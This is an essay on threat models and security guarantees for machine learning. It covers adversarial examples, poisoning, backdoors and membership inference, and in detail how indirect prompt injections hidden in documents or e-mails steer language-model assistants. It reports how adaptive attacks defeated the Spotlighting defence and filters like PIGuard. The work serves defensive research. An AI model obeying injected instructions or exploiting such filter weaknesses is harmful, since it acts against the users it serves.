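# Why a science of security and privacy for machine learning is hard: threat models and measured guarantees

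## Threat models, attacks and guarantees: the basic terms

The security and privacy of machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make trained models fail or extract secrets from them, and how to prevent both. It covers spam filters and face recognition as well as chatbots. Programs that learn from data have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Anyone who can influence the data can influence the program, and reviewers can't check the rule that turns inputs into outputs for mistakes, because no programmer wrote it down. Attacks of this kind date back to at least 2006, when researchers corrupted the data that a security tool learned from to recognise computer worms. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between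 2021 and July 2024.

Many of these papers propose defences, but a defence can stop nearly every attack its designers tried and still leave open whether it is secure. Spotlighting, a defence from Microsoft, is an example. A language model receives the user's request and any document the user wants summarised as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that somebody has hidden in the document. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed marking the untrusted text and telling the model never to obey anything inside the marks. One version replaces every space in the document with a special symbol, and another converts the whole document to a standard encoding. They measured how often attacks succeeded using 1,000 synthetic documents that contained them. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, the symbol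 cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%. The encoding cut it to zero, or to 1.8% when the task was answering questions.

All 1,000 attacks used to test spotlighting were variations on one simple trick, an order to forget earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues reasonably chose it because success is easy to verify, but a thief with access to somebody's inbox would try other things. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting on a benchmark of office-type tasks for assistants that use software tools. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automatic search that kept rewriting the attack against the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human contestants found 265 further attacks that worked.

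The re-test does not match the original exactly. Nasr and colleagues describe a defence that marks text with delimiters, which is closest to a version that Hines and colleagues had advised against and expected an informed attacker to subvert. Still, the 1% and the 95% come from the same defence on the same benchmark, with only the attacker changed.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) hints at why the early numbers looked so good. It describes a version of spotlighting for Google's Gemini models that inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of a retrieved e-mail. This version worked mainly because the markers broke up the tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) of the phrases that trigger an injection. If that is the mechanism, the protection depends on how an attack is spelled, although the designers wanted it to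 depend on who wrote the text.

In *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2016 survey, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues already reported a broad call for such a science. They found the existing work scattered over machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with few attempts at a common vocabulary. The 2018 version by Papernot and colleagues repeats these criticisms of existing work almost word for word. The 2016 survey also classified what adversaries can do and presented a theorem on the tension between accuracy and resistance to attack.

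### What an attack can touch

A model is a function *h*θ(*x*) that takes an input *x* and returns an output. Its parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine how it behaves. During training, an algorithm uses examples to adjust θ until the model's outputs are close to the desired ones. During inference, which follows training, θ stays fixed and the model processes new inputs.

The rest of the discussion uses two example systems. One is an image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign". The other is a language-model assistant that reads its user's e-mail and can send e-mail on the user's behalf.

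An adversary who can reach the training data can poison it by inserting or altering examples so that the finished model misbehaves. Papernot and colleagues describe experiments in which flipping about 40% of the training labels at random was enough to degrade a two-class classifier, and about 30% was enough when the attacker chose the labels more carefully. They also cite a theoretical limit from Kearns. If the adversary controls a fraction β of the training data, no learning algorithm can keep its error to ε unless β ≤ ε/(1+ε). For an error of 10%, the adversary can control at most about 9% of the data. In a backdoor attack, which is a subtler kind of poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in some training examples and later shows the model an input with the same pattern to trigger the planted error.

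Most attackers have no access to a model's training data and have to work with its inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. One early method shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the model's error. Papernot and colleagues report that it caused a near state-of-the-art handwritten-digit classifier to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such alterations have also caused vision systems outside the laboratory to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

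Attacks on language models differ in who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and tries to get the model to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an outsider who has hidden instructions in material that the model reads. Filters have trouble partly because the same text can be harmless or hostile depending on where it comes from. A request to pay fifty dollars into a certain account is ordinary when the user types it, but an attack when it appears in a stranger's document.

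Other attacks seek confidential information without changing the model's behaviour. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training data. If the training data came from patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease. Model extraction recovers information about the model itself, such as its parameters, which may be valuable to a competitor. An adversary can attempt both attacks just by sending queries and studying the replies.

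### Threat models

A threat model states what the adversary wants, knows and can do. It has to limit the adversary, because nobody can secure a system against someone who can do anything. Such an adversary could overwrite the classifier's parameters, or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count the label "dog" as an error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as an integral part of the defence, since without it nobody can say what the defence is for.

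A short threat model for the image classifier is an adversary who wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model (white-box access), and may change each pixel by at most ε. For the e-mail assistant, the threat model that *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives for tool-using assistants in general applies with little change. The user, the model and the software around the model are trusted, and whatever the assistant reads is untrusted. The adversary can place text where the assistant will read it, can try repeatedly, and observes only whether each attempt succeeded (a strict form of black-box access). The adversary's goal is to cause an action that the user's request alone would not have caused, such as sending a message to an address the adversary chose.

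These details change the measured success rates a great deal. PIGuard is a small classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions. Ma and colleagues tested it on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini and found that it let through no fixed attacks. Against an attacker of the kind just described, who adapted using only whether each attempt succeeded, it let through 28.0%. Nasr and colleagues reached a 71% success rate against the same filter, but they also gave the attacker the filter's confidence score and verdict. The two teams' setups differed in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to this extra information. An attack success rate for PIGuard applies only to a given adversary and setup. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, states the general rule that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and that rates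 from different threat models are not directly comparable.

### The form of a guarantee

Once there is a threat model, a claim of security can take an exact form:

*For every adversary in class A, property P of system S fails with probability at most p.*

In symbols, Pr[*P* fails when *a* attacks *S*] ≤ *p* for every *a* in *A*. The threat model defines the class *A*. *S* is the system, which may be a model alone or a model with the software around it. *P* is the property the owner wants to preserve. For the classifier it might be "the label stays correct when no pixel moves by more than ε", and for the assistant "no message goes to an address the user did not approve". The probability *p* allows for chance, for example when the system makes random choices, and in some proofs it is zero. Cryptographers have long worked this way, and Nasr and colleagues note that formal definitions of security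 typically cover all attackers within some limit on computing power.

The key words in the sentence are "for every", because a test covers only the attacks it includes. Hines and colleagues' 1,000 documents covered 1,000 closely related attacks from a class with no obvious limit. One successful attack would have refuted a claim of perfect security, but any number of failed attacks leaves the rest of the class untested. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, calls this an inherent asymmetry of computer security, since observation can show that a system is insecure but never that an arbitrary system is secure.

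One might object that people generalise from samples all the time. A few hundred test pictures give a decent estimate of a classifier's ordinary accuracy, so why not of its security? The trouble is that an adversary does not draw inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a single failure, and for everyday use nobody may care. An adversary goes looking for that one case, and with white-box access may have good directions to it. The quantity of interest is therefore a worst case, which they write as

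E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ], with the maximum over all *x′* such that D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε.

Here *x* is an input with correct answer *y*, *f* is the model, L is the size of its error, and D measures how far the altered input *x′* lies from *x*. Sampling gives a good estimate of E, the average over inputs. The maximum is harder to compute because it covers every permitted alteration, and an exact value is usually infeasible for a model of any substantial size.

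Guarantees in this form are rare in machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues write that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which would hold however much computing power the attacker had. They also write that people adopt many defences because these appear to work in practice. Proofs do exist for narrower properties, for example that small changes to a given picture will not change the label a model gives it.

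### The gap between the best attack and the best proof

Even when nobody can compute the worst case, attacks and proofs can bound it from above and below. Let *R* be the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whatever permitted change the adversary makes. Suppose there are 1,000 test images (all figures in this example are invented). Under the best available attack, the classifier mislabels 400 of them, so *R* is at most 60%. For 400 of the remaining 600, a proof shows that no permitted change can make the classifier mislabel them, so *R* is at least 40%.

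The true figure is between 40% and 60%. For each of the 200 images in between, either the attack was too weak to break it or the method of proof was too crude to cover it, and nobody knows which. A better attack would lower the upper bound and a better proof would raise the lower bound, but neither bound changes when a defence merely survives more tests.

The two figures bound the same quantity only if they concern the same model, the same images and the same threat model. If a defence is meant to resist changes up to a certain total size, an attack that fools the model with changes that respect some other limit may be worth knowing about, as Carlini and colleagues grant, but it does not count as a break and does not lower the upper bound on robustness. The proof covers only 400 particular images and guarantees nothing about new ones. When the quantity measured is a failure, such as leakage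 of private data, the bounds are reversed, so an attack that extracts data gives a lower bound on the leakage and a proof of privacy gives an upper bound.

In Nasr and colleagues' experiment, fixed attacks showed that the Spotlighting defence resisted at most about 99% of attacks. An adaptive search then lowered this upper bound to below 5%. Nobody had proved anything about the defence, so it had no guaranteed lower bound.

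Even the ceiling is easy to misread for the e-mail assistant. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed about 460,000 submissions to a public challenge in which contestants attacked such an assistant. To succeed fully, a hostile message had to reach the model, get past the defences, and make the assistant send an e-mail with the right content to the right destination. Filters caught about half of the submissions, and nearly another half got past the filters without causing any e-mail. Only 0.72% succeeded fully. That percentage is a share of everything the contestants submitted, including failed drafts, so it doesn't show that the assistant is 99% secure. About 3,300 messages still worked, and an attacker needs only one.

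## Can a claim of security be tested scientifically?

Computer security researchers debated whether claims of security can be scientific well before the question came up in machine learning. From 2008 the US government funded workshops, university groups and a prize under the name "Science of Security". In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot compared the results with what philosophers of science had long since settled. They found no clear way in which work under the new label was more scientific than other security research. They blamed much of the trouble on confusing statements that follow from axioms with statements that rest on observation.

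### Proofs and real systems

Deductive statements follow from axioms. Van Oorschot (2018), in *Science of Security*, a talk on the same work, gives the example of somebody who measures a door and finds that *a*² + *b*² does not equal *c*². They would conclude that the door isn't square or the tape slipped, not that Pythagoras was wrong. Inductive statements generalise from observations, for example that penicillin works or that all swans are white. Because they are about the world, observations can also refute them, as a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

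Herley and van Oorschot's argument goes like this:

1. A deductive statement is certain, given its axioms. No observation can contradict it, so by itself it carries no information about the world.
2. An inductive statement is about the world, and a later observation can always show it to be wrong.
3. A proof of security is deductive. It establishes that a mathematical system has some property if certain assumptions hold.
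4. Whether a real system meets those assumptions is an empirical question, which only observation can answer, and never with certainty.
5. A rigorous deduction joined to a less than rigorous observation does not make a rigorous guarantee.

So a proof alone cannot make a real system secure. Faulty programming is one reason, but Herley and van Oorschot insist that it is not the only one. Suppose we prove that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the image classifier's label for a certain picture. The proof covers only the function *h*θ. It does not establish that the program on the server computes exactly that function, or that attackers will keep their changes within ε.

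Physicists deduce facts about the world all the time, so the first step may sound too strong, but Herley and van Oorschot allow for such deductions. Deductions from Newton's laws predict how real objects behave, but only because the laws appear to fit what people observe, and any doubt about that fit carries over to the predictions. An assumption that merely looks reasonable doesn't help much. For example, somebody has to drop a brick and a feather to find out that ignoring the air gives the right answer only for the brick.

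Proofs are still useful because they focus doubt on their assumptions, which helps anyone who later analyses the system. For example, Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that outsiders can tap, and its security rests on a few well-understood assumptions. So after reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised it in practice, Adrian and colleagues could work out where the weakness in the implementations probably lay.

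### The SSH attack and the dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could break it could also, with little extra effort, solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. They had such a proof for a variant of SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson published an attack that recovered text from SSH connections, including those that used the proven variant.

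The attack exploited error handling. When a message fails to decrypt properly, a real implementation reacts differently depending on what went wrong, for instance on how the message was formatted. An attacker can send the receiver small pieces of ciphertext, watch how it reacts, and learn a little about the hidden text each time. The theorem was still true after the attack, because the model behind its proof had left out these differences. In the notation of the previous section, class *A* did not include adversaries who could see how decryption failed, although anyone attacking a real server could.

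*Security Science (SecSci)* (Pavlovic and Seidel, 2025) describes how expert committees have often scrutinised protocols for years and then standardised them, after which other experts broke them on deployment. The only thing the weaknesses had in common was that the modellers had abstracted them away. In most cases, the proofs of security and insecurity were both logically sound but were about different things.

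Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, describes a case from outside cryptography. Murray and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, keeps information confidential under a given policy. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. The Spectre attack appeared about four years later. It exploits the way processors guess which instructions to run ahead of time, which causes small timing differences that can reveal secrets. Confidentiality turned out to require that running time not depend on secrets, which the proof did not cover.

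Sometimes the definition of security is flawed. Grubbs and colleagues built a scheme that satisfied a published definition for systems that search encrypted data, yet revealed every keyword a user searched for. A system could therefore be proven secure under that definition and still provide no useful secrecy. Grubbs and colleagues also broke Mylar, a popular system that relied on the definition.

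Cryptographers disagree about whether a proof can show that a system is secure. Hugo Krawczyk wrote that there can be no empirical evidence for the security of a design, and that only a formal model can show attacks to be infeasible. Victor Shoup went further, arguing that a proof rules out every shortcut, including those nobody has yet imagined, and leaves the attacker only the underlying hard problem. Herley and van Oorschot agree that measurements cannot show that attacks on a real system are infeasible, but argue that a proof can't either, because attackers go after the real system and the proof concerns a mathematical one. They think the phrase "provable security" keeps causing confusion, because security in the sense of avoiding harm cannot be proved mathematically. The cryptographer Mihir Bellare suggested "reductionist security" as a less misleading name.

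Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes are harsher. They examined what some theorems guarantee at the parameter sizes that cryptographers recommend. In one extreme case, the guarantee was only that an attack takes longer than a tiny fraction of a second. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, by contrast, credit provable security with turning cryptography into a science, even though two of them had helped find the SSH attack. They point out that no science offers an absolute guarantee that its results are true. This is a good defence of the method, since a proof rules out whole classes of attack within its model, which no amount of testing can do. But it also implies that the security of the real system remains open to revision.

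The computer scientist Fred Schneider proposed defining science to include deductive results. He argued that this would take nothing away from the natural sciences and would make computer science a science too. He wanted engineers to build systems whose security follows from first principles, and he hoped for laws that would predict the consequences of design choices regardless of the technology. Herley and van Oorschot reply that his definition would blur the distinction between deduction and observation, which security researchers repeatedly overlook. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "science" means. A theorem about a defence is useful whether or not it counts as science, as long as nobody mistakes it for an observation.

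Böhme agrees that a formal claim may fail for the real system, but he thinks that people can keep narrowing the gap between the two. Whoever finds an attack that gets past a method of proof should repair both the system and the method, then look for the next attack. The idea comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described mathematics itself as developing through proofs and counterexamples. To recover its guarantee after Spectre, the seL4 project would have to formalise every way in which a processor's optimisations can depend on a secret, including optimisations that nobody has invented yet. Böhme believes that his procedure resolves the split between deduction and induction, but it looks more like a sensible routine for doing both, because after any number of repairs somebody still has to find out by observation whether the latest model leaves something out.

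### Why nobody can refute "X is necessary for security"

Tests also have limits, because observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Herley drew a consequence from this asymmetry about the rules that security experts give.

Suppose an expert claims that a password must have at least eight characters, with letters, digits and special characters, to be secure. Let *Y* be the set of passwords that will keep an account safe, and *X* the set of passwords that follow the rule. The expert is claiming that every password in *Y* is also in *X*. To refute this, a critic has to produce a password that is in *Y* but not in *X*. The critic can easily find a password outside *X*, but nobody can observe that it is in *Y*, because that depends on everything that will happen to the account. Herley had used a password of six lower-case characters at a major online retailer for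 fifteen years without incident, but a defender of the rule can always answer that thieves have not targeted his account yet.

An expert might define security as something measurable, such as the ability to withstand 10¹⁴ guesses. The claim that a secure password withstands 10¹⁴ guesses is then true by definition, but it implies nothing about whether anyone will break into the account. To draw a conclusion about the account, the expert has to assume something about attackers, for example that they can steal the file of scrambled passwords but cannot make more than 10¹⁴ guesses at its contents. A successful attack could disprove the limit on guesses, but no observation could disprove the assumption that attackers can steal the file, since a file that nobody has stolen so far might still be possible to steal.

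Weakening a claim from "necessary" to "helpful" does not solve the problem. Suppose the claim is that changing passwords regularly improves security, and a study finds that people who do so suffer just as many break-ins as those who don't. Believers can reply that the measure is a second line of defence, which helps only when the first fails. They can also reply that attackers may have been using an easier route, or that the attack may be rare. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would need to follow millions of users for several years to see an effect. Any of these replies could be correct, but if believers can always fall back on one of them, no result can refute the claim.

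Herley worries that rules justified in this way only accumulate, because new attacks give reasons to add rules and no evidence can count as a reason to drop one. He cites a calculation that a person with 100 accounts who follows the advice to use a different password for each, with passwords of moderate strength, has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like learning π to 1,362 places. Each rule may be enough to stop some attack, but people who treat all of them as necessary can demand the impossible. The claim that an e-mail assistant must screen its incoming mail for injected instructions to be secure has the same form, so no evidence could count as a reason to drop it either.

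The history of password rules partly supports his view. In the late 1970s Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended mixing in digits and special characters, because users kept choosing English words. They also recommended storing passwords in scrambled form, which made it difficult to check whether the first recommendation worked, and for about thirty years hardly anyone did. When researchers obtained data, they found that the rules did not have the predicted effect. Zhang and colleagues showed that after a compulsory change, many new passwords are easy to guess from the old ones. Van Oorschot notes that in June 2017 the US standards institute revised its guidance to discourage both complicated composition rules and forced changes.

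So somebody did get a rule removed by arguing against it, which Herley's picture of a ratchet seems to exclude. But the researchers had refuted only more modest claims, such as that the rules lead people to choose passwords that are hard to guess, and not the claim that the rules were necessary for security.

### Claims that an observation could refute

Herley's argument does not apply to claims that a defence is sufficient. The claim "No adversary in class *A* succeeds" is refuted as soon as one of them does. If the claim allows a failure probability *p*, a single success may not be enough to refute it. When *p* is 1%, we should expect about one success in a hundred independent attempts, but thirty would be very hard to attribute to chance. Failed attacks never prove the claim, but they do test it, because they could have succeeded and counted against it. Karl Popper, the philosopher behind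 the demand for falsifiability, required only that a scientific theory be open to such tests.

But the class has to be exact. Herley's example of a useless condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", since one can always say afterwards that the attacker was not motivated enough, or was too motivated. This is the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which any Scotsman who puts sugar in his porridge is declared not a true Scotsman. A defender of the SSH variant could correctly say that the attackers were outside the model and the theorem survived. But if the designers may redraw class *A* after every break, their claim to have secured the system is unfalsifiable, so they need to fix the class before the attacks begin.

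The other refutable kind of claim is about outcomes. Herley writes it as

Outcome(*X* | *cond*) > Outcome(not *X* | *cond*),

where *cond* is a condition under which the measure ought to make a visible difference. An e-mail provider might claim that, among assistants that receive hostile messages, those with a certain filter send half as many unauthorised e-mails as those without. If a large enough trial finds no difference, the claim is false. The size of the promised effect matters too, because it tells other people how large the trial has to be and lets them compare the filter with something cheaper.

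Outcome claims are easier to support than claims about every adversary, but they cover less because they describe only what happened on average with the attackers who appeared. Hines and colleagues' finding that Spotlighting stopped most of their attacks is an outcome claim. Nasr and colleagues later broke Spotlighting, which showed that it does not stop all prompt injections but did not contradict the earlier finding.

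### Adaptive opponents, laws and lifetimes

Herley and van Oorschot argue that the usual standards of science apply to security, though some people consider it a special case. Dan Geer, a judge for the government's science-of-security prize, stressed that the field has "sentient opponents". Bridge builders must cope with storms, but storms don't adapt to better bridges. Herley and van Oorschot respond that no definition of science has ever required a subject without adversaries. Pathogens evolve too, and medical researchers don't ask for an exemption. They add that unscientific fields habitually claim to be unique.

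The reply shows that one can study adaptive opponents scientifically, but not that the findings will remain valid. An attacker can read a paper about a defence and design an attack to get around it, which bacteria evolving resistance to a drug cannot do. Pavlovic and Seidel consider this the essence of security engineering. All engineers guarantee that a system will work if its environment satisfies certain assumptions, but in security the environment includes attackers who actively try to break those assumptions.

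A related complaint is that security has no laws. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported in 2010 that cyber-security is an artificial construction, only weakly tied to the physical universe, and has no fundamental laws like those of physics. A federal research plan of 2011 nevertheless aimed to develop a body of laws within ten years. Herley and van Oorschot side with JASON and think the search for such laws will probably be fruitless, but this doesn't trouble them much, since most of biology also lacks laws of nature and is no less scientific for it.

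Pavlovic (2015), in *Towards a Science of Trust*, is more positive and compares security claims to scientific theories. He takes a passage in which the physicist Richard Feynman explains that experiments can prove a theory wrong but never right, and substitutes security claims for theories. A precisely defined claim has consequences that people can test. If the system survives every test, it is "simply not proved insecure", and a wider range of attacks may break it later. Every security claim therefore has a lifetime, as cryptographers have long accepted for keys. Ten years later, Pavlovic and Seidel repeat the point and conclude that people should treat security claims as scientific theories, not theorems.

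Taken literally, the idea that security claims have lifetimes means that every claim eventually fails, which goes further than Feynman's point that a claim might fail. Without a date for the failure, by Herley's reasoning, no observation could refute the idea. It makes better sense as advice, because claims of security hold relative to a description of the system and a model of the attacks, and both go out of date.

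### Is falsification too narrow a test?

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, think that much of this debate relies on an outdated philosophy of science. They trace the demand for universal laws, and the habit of judging theories by logical tests such as falsification, to the logical empiricists, a movement that began in Vienna between the wars. By 1970 critics had changed its doctrines beyond recognition. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists reason from model cases and not from logical statements that an observation can contradict. Nancy Cartwright argues that even the laws of physics are true of physicists' models and not directly of the world. JASON contrasted cyber-security with the laws of biology, but the existence of laws in biology is disputed.

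Spring and colleagues also object that Popper's criterion gives no advice on how to design a reliable observation or what concepts to describe it in. They consider these questions more important than whether a statement is falsifiable. They want researchers to look for the mechanism behind a phenomenon, then evaluate the explanation by repeating the observation, varying it and seeking corroboration from other specialisms. Careful observation can replace a controlled experiment that would be unethical or too risky. By this standard, security research is already a science, and the useful question is why it so often produces unsatisfactory results.

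This view has some merit. The most informative finding about Google's version of Spotlighting was probably that it works by breaking up trigger phrases, rather than any success rate, because anyone who knows the mechanism can guess what sort of attack would get through. Falsification is also messier in practice than in Popper's slogan, as Herley and van Oorschot admit in an appendix. Every test depends on background assumptions, for example that the equipment works. If an attack on a classifier fails, the classifier may be robust, or the attacker's code may have a bug.

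But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither expects laws, and both want theory and observation to stay in contact. A proposed mechanism can also be wrong, and researchers find that out by testing its predictions. Spring and colleagues mostly add guidance on how to do this testing well, and they give no reason to accept a claim that would fit any result.

### Explicit assumptions and severe tests

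Whichever philosophy one prefers, a security paper ought to list its assumptions, including the ones that everybody in the field supposedly knows. For a defence of a machine-learning model this means a threat model, fixed in advance, together with any assumption that connects the proof or the benchmark to the system people will use. Nobody objects to this in principle, and few papers do it. The organisers of one workshop tried for three years to make authors state their hypotheses explicitly. It had almost no effect, because enforcing the rule would have left them without any papers. Herley and van Oorschot suggest borrowing a question from the biophysicist John Platt: what experiment would disprove your hypothesis? An author who can't answer has probably left an assumption unstated or made the claim too vague. (A guarantee that outsiders can verify needs more than a good answer, but it needs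 at least that.)

Someone then has to run the experiment and seriously try to refute the claim. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. By that standard, Hines and colleagues' test of Spotlighting on 1,000 documents was mild, and a test against an attacker who keeps adapting to the defence is much more severe. Re-evaluations that use such attackers are the closest the field comes to routinely trying to refute security claims.

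## How to state what an adversary can do

To fix the class of adversaries before the attacks begin, designers must be able to describe it exactly. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of the model's life when they happen, and the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model needs to specify each of these, along with limits on how much the adversary can do and a test for whether an attack worked.

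### The parts of a threat model

Papernot and colleagues begin with the adversary's goals, using the traditional security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An adversary may want to learn secrets such as the training data, control the model's outputs, or make the model too slow or unreliable to use. Vassilev and colleagues add misuse for generative systems such as chatbots. Goals also differ in how specific they are. Making a classifier label a stop sign as anything else is easier than making it label the sign as "speed limit". Sometimes the adversary doesn't need a wrong label at all. If an intrusion detector raises an alarm only when its confidence passes a threshold, the adversary can avoid the alarm by keeping the confidence below that threshold.

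White-box and black-box access are the ends of a range. An adversary may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or may have only part of the training data. Papernot and colleagues count any of this as white-box knowledge, while others reserve the term for adversaries with full access, so it is safer to list what the adversary knows than to rely on the label. Partial knowledge can be enough for an attack. Inputs that fool one model often fool another, so somebody with similar training data can train a substitute model, search for inputs that fool it, and submit only those to the target.

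During training, some adversaries can only read the data, while others can poison it. A few can tamper with the learning algorithm, which is very hard to defend against. Systems that keep learning after release have no clear boundary between training and use. For example, anyone who can send messages to a spam filter that keeps learning can influence its training data without being given access to it.

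For attacks after training, the threat model should specify where the adversary can intervene between the outside world and the model's output. In a self-driving car, a camera produces an image, software prepares it, the model labels it and the car brakes. An adversary who can edit the digital image has more freedom than one who can only put a sticker on a road sign, because the camera and the light may spoil the sticker's effect. However, a classifier still mislabeled some adversarial examples after Kurakin and colleagues printed them and photographed the printouts. The threat model should also specify whether the adversary sees the model's full set of probabilities, only its label or nothing.

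A threat model also sets limits on the attacker, for example on the size of a change, the number of queries and the computing time. It should specify who moves first, which people easily forget. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why the order matters. If attackers have to commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and train on them. Any method that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed statistical pattern, which a new model can learn to recognise. If the defender moves first, the model has to withstand every method that anyone devises afterwards. Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors of adversarial examples by designing attacks against them, and Gilmer and colleagues think that clearer rules might have avoided this cycle of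 proposing and breaking defences.

### Stronger and weaker adversaries

If every adversary in class *A* is also in class *B*, then a guarantee that holds for every adversary in *B* also holds for every adversary in *A*. Likewise, if some adversary in *A* can break the system, then so can some adversary in *B*. This is why people who prove guarantees like to assume the strongest adversary they can, while people who demonstrate attacks like to assume the weakest.

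In Papernot and colleagues' example of network intrusion detection, an insider who has the detector's model is strictly stronger than an eavesdropper who sees only the network traffic. A detector that resists the insider therefore resists the eavesdropper.

The ordering also provides a quick check on published results. White-box attackers can always ignore their extra knowledge and act like black-box attackers, so a defence can't be more robust against them. When a paper reports that it is, Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and take it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete, perhaps because the stronger attack got stuck during its search. The same applies when a defence seems more robust against attackers who want any wrong label than against attackers who want a particular one.

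Many pairs of adversaries can't be ranked, because each can do something the other can't. Madry and colleagues built a classifier of handwritten digits to resist a white-box attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By 2018 many researchers had tried and failed to break it within those limits. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit on pixel changes and drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle. They needed no access to the model's parameters, and the classifier made a mistake after a median of six queries. When they changed only unimportant background pixels, leaving the digit perfectly readable, the classifier's robustness fell to zero. Their adversary knew less than the one Madry and colleagues had assumed but could make larger changes, so robustness against one didn't imply robustness against the other.

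### Kerckhoffs's principle and computing time

Cryptographers aim to design systems that stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about them except the key, a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 for military ciphers. Designs leak through captured equipment, former employees and patient guesswork, and are slow to replace, whereas a key is short and random, and its owner can change it in minutes.

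For a machine-learning system, the principle means assuming that the adversary knows the architecture, the training method and the defence. The model's parameters make a poor key because replacing them means retraining the model, and they are exposed to model extraction. Papernot and colleagues also note that companies compress models and install them on smartphones, where the phone's owner may be able to reverse engineer them. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each query are closer to a real key.

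Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrecy as an extra obstacle, but if a claim of security depends on secrecy, outsiders can't check it. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, whose paper on language models is discussed below, accept that companies have protected users partly by hiding how their defences work. They add that preventing researchers from analysing systems has led to severe breaches.

A threat model can also limit the adversary's computing power, as most cryptographic ones do, but the limit has to be set very high. A common standard in cryptography is that the best known attack should take about 2¹²⁸ operations, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion operations a second. Suppose instead that the best known attack on a classifier takes three days on one processor. An attacker who rents a hundred processors can finish in about 43 minutes if the work divides evenly, and may then be able to use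 the result many times. Cryptographers also trust their estimate because experts have spent decades looking for faster attacks, whereas three days may only be the running time of the first attack someone wrote.

Query limits are different because the attacker has to send queries to the owner's machine, where the owner can count and refuse them. But they don't limit how much the attacker can practice on a substitute model.

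### A threat model for the image classifier

With these parts in hand, a complete threat model for the image classifier takes seven lines:

- Goal: any label other than the correct one.
- Knowledge: the architecture, the parameters θ, the training data and every detail of the defence, except random numbers it has yet to draw.
- Access at training: none.
- Access at inference: the adversary receives a picture *x* that they did not choose, and passes an altered version *x′* directly to the model.
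- Limit on the change: |*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value *i*, where all values lie between 0 and 1.
- Limits on queries and computing time: none.
- Success: *h*θ(*x′*) ≠ *y*, where *y* is the correct label of *x*.

Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the adversary may change each value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so there can be up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted pictures. That is too many to try, but it is easy to check whether a particular picture is permitted.

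Limits of this kind came from research on a surprising failure of image classifiers, not from a study of attackers. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that changes too small for people to see could make classifiers fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then proposed that no change below a certain size should change the label a classifier assigns. This is convenient because a tiny change can't turn a cat into a dog, so the altered picture has the same correct label as the original, and a computer can score the result without a person having to relabel the picture. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the inventors meant it as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

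A numerical limit also let researchers compare their defences and let hundreds of papers build on the same rules. A limit of eight is small enough to preserve what a picture shows and large enough for an attacker to fool an undefended model, but nothing about security singles out that number. Once many papers had used it, later ones had a good reason to use it too.

### Are real attackers so limited?

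Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty recent papers on defences, many of which presented small changes as a security threat. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, but couldn't find a compelling example.

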